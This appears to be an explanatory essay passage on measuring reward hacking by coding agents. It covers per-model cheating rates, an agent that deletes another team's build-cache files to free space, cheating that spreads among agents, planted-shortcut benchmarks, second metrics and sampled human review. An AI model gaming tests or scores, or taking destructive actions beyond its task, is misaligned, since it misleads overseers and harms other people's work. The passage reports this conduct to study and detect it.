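Models differ widely in how often they cheat. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. One of its tests measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Averaged over 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

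The full range is wider still. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports rates of 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, compared with 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 (confidence interval 1.2% to 7.8%). The test repeats each variant only five times, so the figures are too imprecise to rank models with similar scores, but they are precise enough to distinguish the best from the worst.

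In one scenario, a user asked an agent to free up space in a shared build cache, which stores files that developers reuse. The agent deleted 9,100 MB of files that another team was still using. This increased the free space, just as deleting an ownership check reduces the line count.

These rates don't predict how often an agent would game an attack surface score. Splitting a function or using a package isn't ordinarily considered cheating, so a model that never tampers with a test could still learn to write such code if training rewarded it. The rates also describe finished models, while a reward acts on a model still in training. They do suggest that a team can't assume a metric is safe for one model just because it caused no trouble with another.

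Whether an agent cheats depends on its setting as well as its model. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. The rate was 94% among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, and 34% after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat.

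Coding agents often work in a repository with many patches from other agents. If one agent merges its routes to improve its score, the next may copy the pattern. Vaid's results suggest that rejecting such a patch isn't enough to prevent this if other agents can still read it. A team could hide rejected patches from other agents, but those agents would also lose the chance to learn from honest failures.

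A team could also measure how easily agents can game its score before using the score in training. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants detectable shortcuts in coding tasks so that a program can count how often agents take them. The same method would work with a service whose routes an agent could merge to lower the score without lowering the risk. It would detect only the shortcuts the team had planted.

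### A second measure and a human reader

A second metric helps only if it doesn't fall for the same reason as the first. The logo function would score better on lines, branches and diff size without its checks, so adding more counts of this kind would make the team more confident without giving them new information about the risk. Trying to upload an oversized file would show that removing the checks made the function less safe. Brown and Pande objected to counting gadgets for a similar reason, since what an attacker can do with the gadgets matters more than how many there are.

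Kadam's experiments show how an independent measure can change the assessment of a method. In one method, models were shown a static analyser's findings and could revise their code. This led to fewer findings than best-of-n, but a language model judge rated the revised code lower for every model tested. Language model judges have a known bias related to length, so these ratings aren't fully reliable. Still, a team that looked only at the findings would have seen only improvement. Only 70 of the 628 studies in the review included any measure of quality other than the one targeted for improvement.

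Adding a second metric takes more compute and doesn't settle what to do when the two conflict. Sometimes a person has to read the patch to determine which is right.

Human review works best when it includes patches that no tool has flagged. NIST, the US standards agency, used an automated tool to look for cheating in records of agents' work, and people confirmed every successful case that NIST reported. This review removes false alarms, but NIST acknowledges that the tool may have missed some cases. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, also treats the counts from its automated monitor as lower bounds.

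Reviewing a random sample of patches can find what the tools miss, but the sample has to be fairly large. If 1% of patches game the score, a reviewer who reads 100 of them has a 63% chance of seeing at least one. Raising that to 95% takes about 300 patches, or 50 hours at ten minutes each. Both percentages assume that the reviewer recognizes the problem every time. Reading the patches whose scores improved most, as Chapados and colleagues did, takes much less time and is more likely to turn up gaming, but it can't show how common gaming is.
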